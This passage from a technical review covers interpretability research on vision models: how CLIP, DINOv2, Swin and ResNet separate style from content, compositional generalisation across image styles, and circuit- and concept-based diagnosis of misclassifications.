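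The separation is less clean than the ratios suggest. When Saha and colleagues looked at only the nearest neighbour, using Swin-Base with the invertible map, the content part was 86% worse than the style part at finding a matching style, but the style part was only 31% worse than the content part at finding the same scene. So the content part has lost most of the style, but the style part still holds a good deal of information about what is in the picture.

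ResNets are the main exception. None of the three kinds of map separated content from style in any ResNet tested, and Saha and colleagues suggest that these networks store style in a form that a linear map can't isolate. The search for a map may also have failed. Rotations include the reorderings as special cases, so the best rotation should do at least as well as the best reordering. But ResNet-50's style ratio fell from 1.29 with reorderings to 1.15 with rotations. The drop doesn't prove that the search failed, because the loss doesn't measure this ratio directly, but it does make it premature to draw the same conclusion about all ResNets.

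The same division sorted images from outside the training set. On the cue-conflict images, the content part grouped pictures by the class of their shape and the style part by the class of their texture, although both parts were good at matching textures. The style part better predicted activity in people's early visual areas, while the content part better predicted activity in the later areas involved in recognising objects.

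### Whether the map creates the separation

A map with so many adjustable numbers might produce a division that isn't in the network. To check this, Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels and trained the maps again. The ratios stayed close to 1, so the method can't separate arbitrary groups of images. They also tested the method on ten handwritten digits in 100 styles. It separated content from style, but not an image's exact content from the digit it shows, which should be impossible because the exact content determines the digit. The original result held for many sizes of the two parts, as long as neither took up more than about 40% of the dimensions.

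These controls are good evidence that the models' activations contain the separation between content and style. They don't show that training produced it, and running the method on networks with random weights would help settle that. Some of the learned maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, which means they rely partly on directions in which the original activations hardly vary. Later computation may not be sensitive to those directions.

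A bigger limitation is that the vision experiments measure only retrieval. They show that the style part helps to find images in the same style, but they don't test whether a classifier would still recognise the objects without it. Saha and colleagues ran this kind of test on small recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step. The networks were trained to identify either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, and reached 87% accuracy on both. Removing the motion part lowered accuracy to 51% for motion but only to 84% for colour. Removing the colour part lowered it to 56% for colour and 85% for motion.

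Being able to retrieve information from a representation does not mean that the network depends on it. In the same networks, an older method found a single direction that explained 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion, but removing this direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Swin-Base's classifier could also work without the style part of the representation, or it could depend on it heavily.

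Saha and colleagues say the next step is to test recognition, which should be easy. The class logits are weighted sums of the same activations that the map divides, so researchers could calculate how much the style part adds to each logit. For the mislabelled painting, removing that part should lower the logit of the wrong class and barely change the logit for "cat".

Style transfer also leaves most of a photograph's outlines in place, so a map trained on restyled photographs may well classify a cubist painter's changes of shape as content, not style.

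### How much style CLIP and DINO keep

CLIP's training encourages keeping information about style more than DINO's does. Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *StyleDecoupler*, compared CLIP with DINOv2 by searching art collections for works in the same style as a given work. On WikiArt, CLIP's nearest match was correct for 58.4% of the works and DINOv2's for 40.0%. On their own collection, which includes more Chinese painting and children's illustration, the figures were 66.8% and 36.4%. They conclude that models trained only on images suppress style. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) likewise reports that DINOv2's vectors are much better for matching content than for matching style.

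Jia and colleagues use this difference to extract style from CLIP. They first train DINOv2 to produce vectors in CLIP's space. They then build a style vector *s* from CLIP's image vector and a written description of the style, and a content vector *c* from DINOv2's vector and a written description of the content. Finally, they subtract part of the overlap:

*s*′ = *s* − *α* · (*s* · *c* / |*c*|²) · *c*, with *α* = max(0, 1 − sim(*s*, *c*))

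If both vectors have length one and a similarity of 0.6, *α* is 0.4 and the method removes 0.24 of the 0.6. It leaves some overlap on purpose because some styles do go with certain subjects. The written descriptions alone raised accuracy on WikiArt from 58.4% to 62.1%, and subtracting the content vector raised it to 63.6%. That further gain of only 1.5 percentage points is weak support for the idea that DINOv2 supplies pure content.

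A low retrieval score also doesn't mean that a model has discarded style. University of Toronto's *Zero-shot style transfer and content/style probing* combines each of 1,000 photographs of objects with each of 1,000 paintings to make a million images. The style-transfer algorithm adjusts the photograph's activations in one layer of a CNN so that each channel has the same average and spread as it does for the painting, then converts the result back into an image. The paper tests five transformers, including CLIP, DINOv3 and one trained on labels. When images were compared by their class tokens from the late layers, the nearest image had the same style less than 1% of the time in all five models. A linear probe that reduces the class token to 256 numbers raised this to about 88%.

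The style information was present, but it had little effect on the distances between images. If the differences between objects are ten times as large as the differences between styles, a cat in charcoal will be closer to a cat in oils than to a dog in charcoal, even if one direction encodes the charcoal perfectly. This would also explain why CLIP does so badly on the Toronto images and so well on WikiArt. Every object in the Toronto images comes in every style, so the nearest image is usually the same object in another style. WikiArt contains work by real artists, who return to favourite subjects, so an image with matching content often matches in style too.

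DINOv2's lower scores on art therefore show that style contributes less to the distances between its vectors than to the distances between CLIP's. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* reports that training a further model on DINOv2's vectors produced large gains in style retrieval, so the vectors must still contain information about style.

The Toronto probes don't completely separate content from style. University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* reports that when the style probe retrieves an image in the wrong style, that image often shows the same kind of object. Such errors become more common in later layers and with larger probes. The style part of Swin-Base had the same weakness. The content probe makes the opposite mistake, at least in some chosen examples, such as matching a broccoli to a lobster in the same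 style. One algorithm produced all the styles in both probes' training images, so the 88% result may not carry over to real paintings.

How well style and content separate depends on the layer as well as on training. *Chameleon* (2026), a system for inserting objects into pictures, takes style and content from different ranges of layers, because late layers (18 to 20) are much better at separating images by content. *Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models* (2025) tracks both properties through a vision-language model. The image network preserved style strongly while becoming more selective for content from layer to layer. The language model then strengthened content at the expense of style. Prompts could shift the balance modestly, as they can for shape and texture, but content remained dominant in the deeper layers.

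### Which concepts a model uses to name a style

In all these experiments, researchers decided in advance what counted as style. Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, instead asked vision-language models to name the style of a work and looked for the concepts behind the answers. They used three sets of images covering early modern art, modern art and architecture, with five styles in each set. Their main model, Qwen3, correctly identified the style of 71% of the early modern works, which range from Northern Renaissance to Realism.

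They cut each picture into 16 tiles, asked the model for the style of each tile, and recorded its activations as it began to write the answer. They then approximated each tile's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 128, much as a sparse autoencoder does. They treated each direction as a concept and interpreted it by looking at the tiles that activate it most. Some concepts concern form, such as dense cross-hatching in a black-and-white engraving, others concern content, such as trees, and many combine the two.

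A linear classifier could predict the model's answer for a tile from these concepts alone, with up to 95% accuracy in the last layer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the activations come from when the model is naming the style, so they should contain the answer in some form. The interventions are better evidence. Limpijankit and colleagues blurred the four tiles most strongly associated with the correct style, and this lowered the probability of that style more than blurring four random tiles did. The difference was statistically significant in almost all cases.

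Blurring a tile removes everything in it, so this test can't separate the effect of a ship's brushwork from the effect of the ship itself. In a second test, the researchers subtracted single concepts from a tile's activations. The more strongly the classifier associated a concept with a style, the more removing it tended to reduce the probability of that style (a rank correlation of −0.71). This ties the effect to the concepts themselves, but only for tiles, not whole pictures.

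Six art historians on the research team then judged the concepts. They gave 93 of the 128 at least 3 out of 5 for coherence. In a second study, they looked at 50 works, each with three concepts, without knowing which ones the model associated with the work and which were random. The model's leading concepts appeared 75 times. The historians judged 13 of these to be absent from the work and 22, nearly a third, to be irrelevant to the style the model had named. They judged more than 90% of the random concepts irrelevant. So the model mostly uses evidence that experts accept. However, the historians agreed only moderately with one another about the styles themselves, so their judgements are an imperfect standard.

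Some of the disagreement arose because the model relied more on content than the historians did, such as by associating trees and forests with Romanticism. Romantic painters often painted nature, but the historians did not regard a forest on its own as a sign of the style. Other disagreements involved concepts with several aspects. One such concept consists mainly of Gustave Doré's black-and-white illustrations for Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The model used it both when correctly labelling a colour painting by Rossetti as Romantic and when wrongly labelling Bruegel's *The Triumph of Death* as Baroque. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the model connects different aspects of the concept with different styles, but they did not trace the circuits that would show this.

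This reliance on content may be reasonable, because art historians define a style partly by what its artists depicted, and in real collections the subject is useful evidence of the style. Saha and colleagues removed that link by rendering every scene in every style. A direction that captures style in their images may therefore miss much of what a model uses to recognise Romanticism in a museum's collection.

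Image generators show a similar mixture. In *The Cow of Rembrandt*, Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) gave Stable Diffusion XL 16,000 prompts that combined 80 subjects with 50 artists or movements. They used the model's attention to map which parts of each picture the subject word and the style word influenced. These two maps usually overlapped less than the maps for other pairs of words in the prompt. The subject word mainly affected the object, while the style word mainly affected the background and textures. However, content and style can affect different regions of a picture without occupying separate directions in the model's activations. Rembrandt was the only artist for whom the overlap was larger than usual. When asked for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, the model produced a carrot accompanied by a woman.

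## When recognition carries over to a style not seen with that class

Suppose a model learns from photographs of cats and dogs and from sketches of cats, but not from sketches of dogs. Classifying a sketched dog correctly would be compositional generalisation, because the class and the style both appeared in training but never together. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) used this example to introduce their experiments on CLIP. They also tested domain generalisation, in which training includes no sketches at all. Their models often did just as well at this, although it ought to be harder.

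### Adding a class to a style

Recognising the sketched dog is easy if the model's vector for an image is the sum of a class vector and a style vector:

*z*(class, style) = *u*(class) + *v*(style)

Subtracting the vector of a photographed cat from the vector of a photographed dog cancels the style and leaves *u*(dog) − *u*(cat). Adding this difference to the vector of a sketched cat gives the exact vector of a sketched dog.

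The classifier also has to rely on the right direction. The table shows three invented cases in which each image has a vector of two numbers. The classifier learns from the first three images, and standard training tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. In all three cases, an image is classified as a dog under that boundary if its first number is positive.

| Case | Photographed cat | Photographed dog | Sketched cat | Sketched dog | Answer for sketched dog |
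|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, perpendicular | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | dog |
| Additive, slanted | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−2.5, 2) | (−0.5, 2) | cat |
| Interacting | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) | (−0.5, 2) | cat |

In the perpendicular case, sketching changes only the second number, so the first still identifies the class. In the slanted case, the vectors also add, but sketching lowers the first number by 1.5, enough to move the dog across the boundary. A score of four times the first number plus three times the second would classify all four images correctly, but the three training images provide no reason to prefer it.

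In the interacting case, sketching changes the dog's vector differently from the cat's. This could happen if the model recognised dogs mainly by their fur, which a line drawing omits. The three training images have the same vectors as in the perpendicular case, so no method of training the classifier on them could distinguish the two cases.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that under certain conditions only the perpendicular arrangement meets two requirements. A linear classifier trained on any permitted selection of combinations must get every combination right, and it must give the same probabilities whichever selection it was trained on. If each concept has two values and training uses a standard loss, these requirements are met if and only if the vectors are additive, with perpendicular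 directions for different concepts.

The theorem requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, so it would not cover a model that labelled every sketch correctly but whose confidence changed slightly with each retraining. The proof also keeps the image network fixed and retrains only the classifier, whereas CLIP's training also trains the image network.

### How close trained models come to adding

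If the vectors are additive, a few combinations of class and style are enough to work out the rest. For example, training might cover cats in photographs and sketches, dogs in sketches and paintings, and horses in paintings and photographs. The vector for a sketched horse is then the painted horse minus the painted dog plus the sketched dog. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proves that two combinations for each class and each style are enough in this ideal case. The proof assumes that the class and style vectors have no unnecessary overlap, which becomes less realistic as the number of classes and styles grows.

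Networks trained on few combinations do not develop such vectors. Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on simple images with two labelled properties, such as the colour and identity of a digit. When each property had three values and each value appeared in two combinations, accuracy was close to 100% on the training combinations, but digit recognition fell by about 78% on new ones. In a related test with up to four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy still fell by 60 to 80%.

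Adding new combinations worked much better. When training covered 25 to 75% of the possible combinations, a probe could read both properties perfectly, but the network's accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60 to 80%. Above 75% coverage, the vectors became largely additive and accuracy exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators, where the number of distinct combinations mattered more than dataset size.

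Large pretrained models fall somewhere in between. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging over all images that share it, then measured how well sums of these vectors reproduce the real ones:

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the sums) / (total variance of the image vectors)

They applied this only to the directions that linear probes used to read the concepts. For CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, *R*² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights.

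Models with a higher *R*² were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This is a correlation across models, and stronger training could improve both. The main tests used controlled images in which the concepts were properties such as shape, position and background, so they provide little direct evidence about artistic style. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) also tested a more natural case, using generated product photographs of two objects with patterned surfaces. An additive description picked out the correct image from 625 in 54% of cases, which is far above chance.

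### Training CLIP with and without sketches

Kempf and colleagues tested the effect of style by training CLIP models from scratch and controlling which classes appeared in which styles. Their photographs came mainly from ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet images with their titles, tags and descriptions. The other styles came from DomainNet, which shows 345 classes in photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They held back 15 classes for testing, including lion, banana, pizza and saxophone.

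For each style they wanted to test, they compared four training mixtures. Every mixture contained photographs of all the classes.

- *Photographs only* contained almost nothing else.
- *Other styles* added every DomainNet style except the one being tested.
- *Photographs and partial exposure* added the tested style, but only for the 330 classes they had not held back.
- *Other styles and partial exposure* combined both additions.

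As an upper limit, they also trained models on data that included the 15 test classes in the tested style. They kept the training sets for each tested style similar in size, so adding a style meant using fewer images of the others. They tested each model on images of the 15 classes in the tested style, and it could choose among all 345 class names. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

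| Training mixture | Sketches | Clip art | Paintings | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% | 20.3% | 34.1% | 0.8% |
| Other styles | 30.1% | 27.4% | 33.8% | 4.8% |
| Photographs and partial exposure | 19.2% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 2.0% |
| Other styles and partial exposure | 28.1% | 27.6% | 34.6% | 1.7% |
| Other styles, with the test classes included | 44.3% | 36.6% | 41.8% | 51.5% |

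Training on clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the models had not trained on any of DomainNet's sketches. Adding sketches of 330 other classes did not raise it further. Training on sketches of the test classes raised accuracy to 44.3%, or to 50.3% when the mixture contained only photographs and sketches, probably because there was room for more sketches. The upper limit therefore also depends on the mixture.

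Adding more styles did not always improve accuracy. On paintings, it was about 34% with or without the extra styles, perhaps because paintings often contain nearly as much detail as photographs. When the researchers added styles one at a time, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles contributed little or slightly reduced it. Sketches improved accuracy on clip art the most. Doodles helped less with clip art once the mixture included sketches, and Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model learns similar contour features from both.

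An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on class labels also did better with more styles, though its accuracy stayed below CLIP's. The benefit of varied styles therefore doesn't depend on captions. Transformers also benefited, but a small vision transformer improved only from 5.9% to 8.2% on sketches.

### Why sketches of other classes can fail to help

The drop from 30.1% to 28.1% is small. Accuracy varied by about one percentage point between runs, and partial exposure made no real difference for clip art. More surprisingly, thousands of sketches of other classes brought no improvement.

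Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns the shortcut that a sketch always belongs to a class that appeared as sketches in training. For example, the shape of a sketched lion might add 5 to the logit for "lion" and 4 to the logit for "dog". If training included sketched dogs but no sketched lions, the grey lines may add 2 more for "dog" and nothing for "lion". "Dog" then has the higher logit, 6 to 5, even though the model detected the lion's shape. This resembles the slanted case in the earlier table, because the change of style also moves the image towards particular classes.

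To test the explanation, the researchers replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches of ImageNet classes that do not occur in DomainNet. The model could still learn what sketches look like, but the classes it saw sketched were no longer among the possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 test classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, closing just over half of the gap to 44.3%. In the mixture without other styles, it rose from 19.2% to 27.1%.

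The unrelated sketches came from a different collection, so they may simply have been better training material. In a further experiment, the researchers kept these sketches and gradually removed sketches of the classes that were possible answers. With two exceptions, accuracy rose as fewer of those classes remained, which makes better training material less likely to be the whole explanation. Letting the original model choose only among the 15 test classes would be another useful check. If the shortcut is the problem, most of the model's disadvantage should disappear, because looking like a sketch would not favour any of the 15.

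The shortcut also makes a low score for compositional generalisation harder to interpret. A model may have good features for a sketched lion and still give the wrong answer because it is biased towards other classes. Adding sketches of the test classes can correct this bias, but accuracy rose only roughly in proportion to the number the researchers added, so a handful was not enough.

### The failure on doodles

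Recognition failed much more clearly on DomainNet's doodles. In one comparison, the model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of 330 classes recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% from the other 15. Its ability to classify doodles did not transfer to classes such as lions, which it had seen in every style except doodles.

The captions were one possible cause. Half of the captions for DomainNet images named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", and half used a neutral word such as "image" or "picture". Captions that mention doodles could lead the model to give all doodles similar vectors, away from other pictures of the same objects, and the doodles did form a separate cluster. Kempf and colleagues therefore trained another model with only neutral captions. Its vectors for doodles were closer to those for the other styles, but accuracy on the 15 classes fell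 to 0.7%.

This result is informative because the researchers changed the model instead of only observing it. Bringing the final vectors of different styles closer together was not enough to make the model generalise. A network could, for instance, have one circuit that leads from photographs to "pizza" and another from doodles to "pizza", both producing similar final vectors. The doodle circuit would work for classes with doodles in the training set, but it would not help the network recognise a doodle of a lion if the training set had none.

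### Comparing representations and circuits

To look for separate circuits, Kempf and colleagues first compared activations within the network using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For one style, they calculated the average activations for each class and made a table *K* of how similar every pair of classes is. They made a second table *L* for another style and computed

CKA(*K*, *L*) = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √[HSIC(*K*, *K*) · HSIC(*L*, *L*)]

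HSIC measures how strongly the entries of two tables vary together. The score is near 1 if lions are close to penguins and far from pizzas in both photographs and sketches, and other pairs also match. Doodles had the lowest scores, and the gap was wider for the 15 held-out classes.

*Dogs aren’t Cars* warns that when images span many categories, CKA can measure shared competence at a task more than shared representation. The concern applies here because averaging over each class leaves only differences between categories. If a layer can't distinguish a doodled lion from a doodled pizza, its table for doodles will differ from its table for photographs. A low score may therefore be another measure of the failure rather than an explanation of it.

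The researchers then introduced mechanistic similarity, which compares the circuits behind the activations. They built a circuit for each class in each style, such as "dog" in sketches, in two steps:

1. They estimated how much the class's logit would change if they set each neuron to zero, using gradients at ten points between zero and the neuron's actual activation. They kept the top 10% of neurons in each layer.
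2. For each of these neurons, they used the same method to find the three earlier neurons with the greatest influence on it. These became the circuit's connections.

They compared the circuits for the same class in two styles, starting with the neurons alone. If *A* and *B* are the sets of neurons that the two circuits use in a layer, the overlap is

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Two circuits of 100 neurons each that share 40 have an overlap of 40/160, or 0.25. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two random sets of 100 would share about ten, giving an overlap of about 0.05. The circuits for doodles shared the fewest neurons with those for other styles.

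Two circuits can contain the same neurons but connect them differently, so a second score, the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, also compares their connections. Every neuron starts with a label. In each of three rounds, the method gives it a new label that encodes its current label and those of the neurons connected to it. Neurons in the two circuits therefore get the same new label only if their current labels and their neighbours' labels match. By the end, the labels reflect connections up to three steps away. The score counts how often the same labels occur in both circuits, scaled so that identical circuits score 1.

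Doodle circuits scored 0.218 on average when compared with circuits for the same class in other styles. The averages for the other five styles ranged from 0.246 for infographics to 0.281 for clip art. For the 15 held-out classes alone, the doodle score was 0.211, hardly lower than for all classes. This fits the idea that doodles have their own circuit in every class, which would cause errors only for classes without doodles in training.

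### Whether sharing causes generalisation

Kempf and colleagues conclude that a network must share enough of its intermediate features and circuits across styles to generalise. Their evidence shows only that low sharing accompanies failure. To find the circuits, they estimated the effect of muting neurons, but they did not test whether changing how much two styles share affects accuracy. Doodles also lack the texture, colour and detail found in most other styles, which could cause both the unusual circuits and the errors.

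The circuit comparison also relies on one style in one model. Doodles were the only style in which that model had not seen every class during training, so they differed from the other styles in what the model had seen as well as in appearance. Measuring the circuits for sketches in each training mixture would be more convincing, since it would show whether they become more similar to the other circuits as accuracy rises from 19.5% to 36.9%.

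Some evidence links shared features to better recognition across styles. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the final image vectors of CLIP models and compared the most common features for each class in different styles. Adding other styles to the CLIP models' training data raised the overlap by 4.1 percentage points for sketches and 7.1 for clip art. However, these models used CC12M, a larger set of photographs and other web images, because the autoencoders found poor features in the ImageNet-Captions models. Their accuracy on sketches rose only from 48.3% to 51.2%, so the analysis links a small increase in sharing to a small improvement.

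Intervening on the shared parts would test the causal claim. Researchers could find neurons that matter for both photographed lions and sketches of other animals, remove them, and test the model on sketched lions. If sharing helps, this should lower accuracy more than removing equally active neurons that matter for only one style. Researchers could also train a network to use similar intermediate activations for photographs and doodles of the 330 classes. Better accuracy on doodles of the other 15 would be strong evidence that sharing helps.

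### From small models to web-scale CLIP

These training sets contained roughly half a million to ten million images, compared with 400 million for the original CLIP. The small models allow a controlled test because the researchers know fairly well which classes appeared in which styles, which is much harder to know for images collected from the web. Even CC12M contains many sketches and clip art images, which probably explains why the CC12M model reached 48.3% accuracy on sketches before the researchers added any other DomainNet styles. When the CC12M mixture included the other styles, partial exposure to sketches did not reduce accuracy, which was 51.7% with it and 51.2% without it. Without those other styles, partial exposure lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 41.7%.

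A large CLIP model that recognises a sketched dog may therefore have trained on many sketched dogs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) examined this using LAION-200M, a web dataset without near-duplicate images. A classifier separated natural images, which preserve fine texture, from renditions such as sketches and paintings, which flatten or simplify it. Training CLIP models on the separated data showed that a significant portion of CLIP's performance comes from training examples in the tested style. According to Kempf and colleagues, removing all non-natural images reduced generalisation to about the level of models trained on ImageNet.

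In another experiment that Kempf and colleagues discuss, researchers removed only images that closely resembled the sketches in the test set, and accuracy fell only slightly. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the remaining sketches of other things, together with the many other styles, let the model generalise compositionally, as in their own test with unrelated sketches. This result is compatible with that of the earlier experiment, which removed whole styles rather than particular images. But enough sketches of the tested classes may have remained to keep accuracy high.

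Large CLIP models do generalise to some new combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested models on images containing combinations of objects that were absent from each model's training data, although the individual objects were present. The models performed consistently well, and how often the objects occurred in training predicted their performance. However, a new style changes the appearance of the object itself, which these tests did not do. An equivalent test for style would train a web-scale model on everything except sketches of certain classes, but Kempf and colleagues say they lack the computing resources for experiments of that size.

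## How concepts add up to a correct or a wrong class

CLIP's final step is to compute a weighted sum of the evidence for each class, whether it labels a photographed dog correctly or mislabels a sketched dog as "cat". An error can therefore come from the evidence, the weights or both. Researchers can often tell which by looking at the terms of the sum.

### The margin between two classes

With concepts in place of single neurons, the logit of class *c* is

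*z*(*c*) = *b*(*c*) + Σ *a*(*k*) · *w*(*k*, *c*)

where *a*(*k*) is the activation of concept *k* in the last layer before the class scores, *w*(*k*, *c*) is its weight for the class and *b*(*c*) is a constant. The answer depends only on differences between logits. "Cat" beats "dog" if the margin *m* is above zero:

*m* = *z*(cat) − *z*(dog) = *b*(cat) − *b*(dog) + Σ *a*(*k*) · [*w*(*k*, cat) − *w*(*k*, dog)]

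A concept with the same weight for two classes has no effect on the margin between them, however active it is. For example, fur may be the largest term in the "cat" logit and still not affect the choice between cat and dog. It does matter a lot for the choice between cat and school bus.

If the concept is a direction across many neurons, such as a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), its weight for a class is the dot product of that direction and the class's weight vector. The sum must also include a term for what the autoencoder fails to reproduce, which can determine the predicted class when the top scores are close.

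The next table gives an invented example with both constants set to zero. Two photographs show the same cat, wearing a narrow collar in one and a broad collar in the other. The last two columns give each concept's activation.

| Concept | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" | Difference | Narrow collar | Broad collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Pointed ears | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
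| Whiskers | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Collar | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Long snout | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

"Cat" has the higher logit with the narrow collar, 8.5 to 7.0, but "dog" has the higher logit with the broad collar, 9.25 to 8.5. The same four concepts are active both times, and all four are in the picture. The "cat" logit doesn't change, so someone who examined only the evidence for the correct class would find nothing wrong.

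### Four kinds of fault

Starting from the photograph with the narrow collar, where the margin is 1.5, four different faults can turn the answer into "dog".

| Fault | Example | Change in margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept is active where it should not be | A shadow activates "long snout" at 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| A concept is inactive although the thing is there | "Pointed ears" stays at 0 because a painter rendered the ears loosely | −2.0 | −0.5 |
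| A correctly detected concept supports the wrong class | The cat wears the broad collar | −2.25 | −0.75 |
| Correct evidence for the true class is outweighed | A dog beside the cat activates "long snout" at 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The shadow and the real dog produce identical activations, so someone has to look at the picture to tell these two faults apart. The remedies differ. The shadow error needs a better snout feature, and the collar error needs a different weight. If the photograph really does contain a dog, the features and weights may both be fine, and the problem is that the dataset allows only one label per image. When CLIP mistakes a dog with dollar signs written over it for a piggy bank, the finance neuron responds correctly to the dollar signs, but that response is wrongly counted as evidence for a piggy bank.

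Real errors often combine several faults. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) describes a bird classifier whose concepts are nodes that are either on or off. For correctly classified photographs of Bewick's wren, a small brown bird, the five most important nodes are on, on, off, off and on. For one misclassified photograph, the second and fifth nodes are wrongly off, and the third and fourth are wrongly on.

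This distinction depends partly on how one describes the nodes. One of the two inactive nodes is normally off for birds with yellow plumage and on for all others, so one could equally describe its failure to switch on as a false detection of yellow. The descriptions are also uncertain, because a language model wrote them from lists of class names, without images. Switching the four nodes back one at a time would show which of them changed the answer.

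### A schipperke labelled as a soccer ball

Researchers can list contributing concepts for any wrong answer, since something must have produced the winning class's score. Such a list may only describe the calculation. To explain the error, it should also identify something that, if changed, would have produced the correct class. Researchers can test this by making the change.

Kwon and colleagues partly addressed this question using a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 misclassified as a soccer ball. They extracted the photograph's granular circuits from the network's last residual block. Then they zeroed or doubled the activations of the neurons in each circuit and measured how the logit for "schipperke" changed.

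Zeroing one circuit raised the dog's logit more than zeroing any other. The images that activate that circuit resemble typical pictures of soccer balls. Doubling the neurons helped most in a different circuit, which responds to black objects. The network thus appears to have had some evidence for the dog, but also soccer-ball evidence against it.

The experiment covers a single photograph, and Kwon and colleagues report gains in the true class's logit rather than a corrected label. The label also depends on the "soccer ball" logit. Doubling the circuit for black objects could have raised that logit too, perhaps by more than the true class's, because soccer balls often have black patches. Zeroing the soccer-ball circuit probably lowered it, in which case the correction was larger than the reported gain suggests.

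How informative an intervention is also depends on where the neurons are in the network. If a neuron feeds the logits directly, setting it to zero removes exactly *a*(*k*) · *w*(*k*, *c*) from the logit for class *c*, and doubling it adds the same amount. Both results can be calculated from the sum without running the experiment. Interventions on earlier neurons are more informative because later layers can amplify, cancel or replace the change.

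### A concept graph for two errors

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) traces errors back through several layers with an "interlayer concept graph". Its nodes are concepts and its edges show how much one concept contributes to another in a later layer.

To find the concepts in a layer, they take the vector of all channels at one position in each of 50,000 images, choosing positions that contribute more to the output more often. They split these vectors repeatedly into clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a concept vector. The vector *x* at any position of a new image is then approximately

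*x* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …

where each *v* is a concept vector and each *u* is its strength. A penalty on the strengths sets most of them to zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. For each layer, the graph keeps the concepts that contribute most to the class's logit.

To measure an edge, they rebuild the earlier layer from its concepts, run the part of the network between the two layers, and calculate how closely the result points in the direction of the later concept. This gives a score

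*S* = Σ *u*(*i*) · cos(*x̃*(*i*), *v*)

where *v* is the later concept, *u*(*i*) is its strength at position *i*, and *x̃*(*i*) is the vector that the network computes there from the rebuilt layer. The contribution of an earlier concept with strength *u* is

contribution = *u* × average of ∂*S*/∂*u*

They average the gradient while scaling the rebuilt layer from zero to full strength, a method called integrated gradients, and add up the contributions over all positions. A single gradient at full strength could miss a concept whose effect has already levelled off.

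Kim and colleagues tested the edges on 100 ImageNet photographs by deleting earlier concepts in order of their contribution to a later one. The later concept weakened faster with this ranking than with rankings from other attribution methods, which is good evidence that the edges usually identify influential concepts. However, the concepts rebuild each layer only approximately. In the last block of ResNet-50, the part of the vector they fail to reproduce is on average about half as long as the vector itself, and it could contain some of the cause of a misclassification.

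They then used the graph to diagnose two errors. In the first, the network labelled a photograph of a tiger cat as a boxer, a breed of dog. One route through the graph starts in the lower half of the picture, with concepts such as "striped feline face" and "striped feline legs", and leads to "tiger cat". Another starts in the upper half and leads through boxer concepts to "boxer". The network therefore detected the cat, but the boxer evidence outweighed it. This is the fourth fault in the table above if the upper half shows a dog; otherwise, boxer concepts were active where they should not have been.

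The second case is a photograph of a border collie after an adversarial attack, which slightly changes pixels in the directions that do most to produce a wrong answer. After the attack, the network's score was 0.310 for "sea slug" and 0.00084 for "border collie". In the graph, a strong concept for black and white stripes, which normally comes from the collie's fur, combines with a weak concept for a sea slug's wrinkles to produce a "sea slug" concept in a higher layer.

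Kim and colleagues trace the wrinkle concept back to lower concepts such as "white fur" and "white-black rounded ear", none of which is wrong in itself. If the graph is right, the attack worked largely by changing which higher concepts the correct lower concepts combine into. A defence that checked only for false detections in early layers would miss it.

Kim and colleagues discuss only these two misclassified pictures in detail, and they report no intervention that restored "tiger cat" or "border collie". The deletion test supports the edges on average but doesn't confirm the routes in either picture. Kim and colleagues describe the graph as a way to generate plausible explanations and don't claim that it formally identifies causes. A simple test would be to remove the stripe concept from the attacked image. If the graph is right, the "sea slug" logit should fall sharply, and more than it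 would after removing an equally strong concept outside the route. This might not restore "border collie", though, because the stripes are also evidence for the dog.

### Errors predicted from the parts

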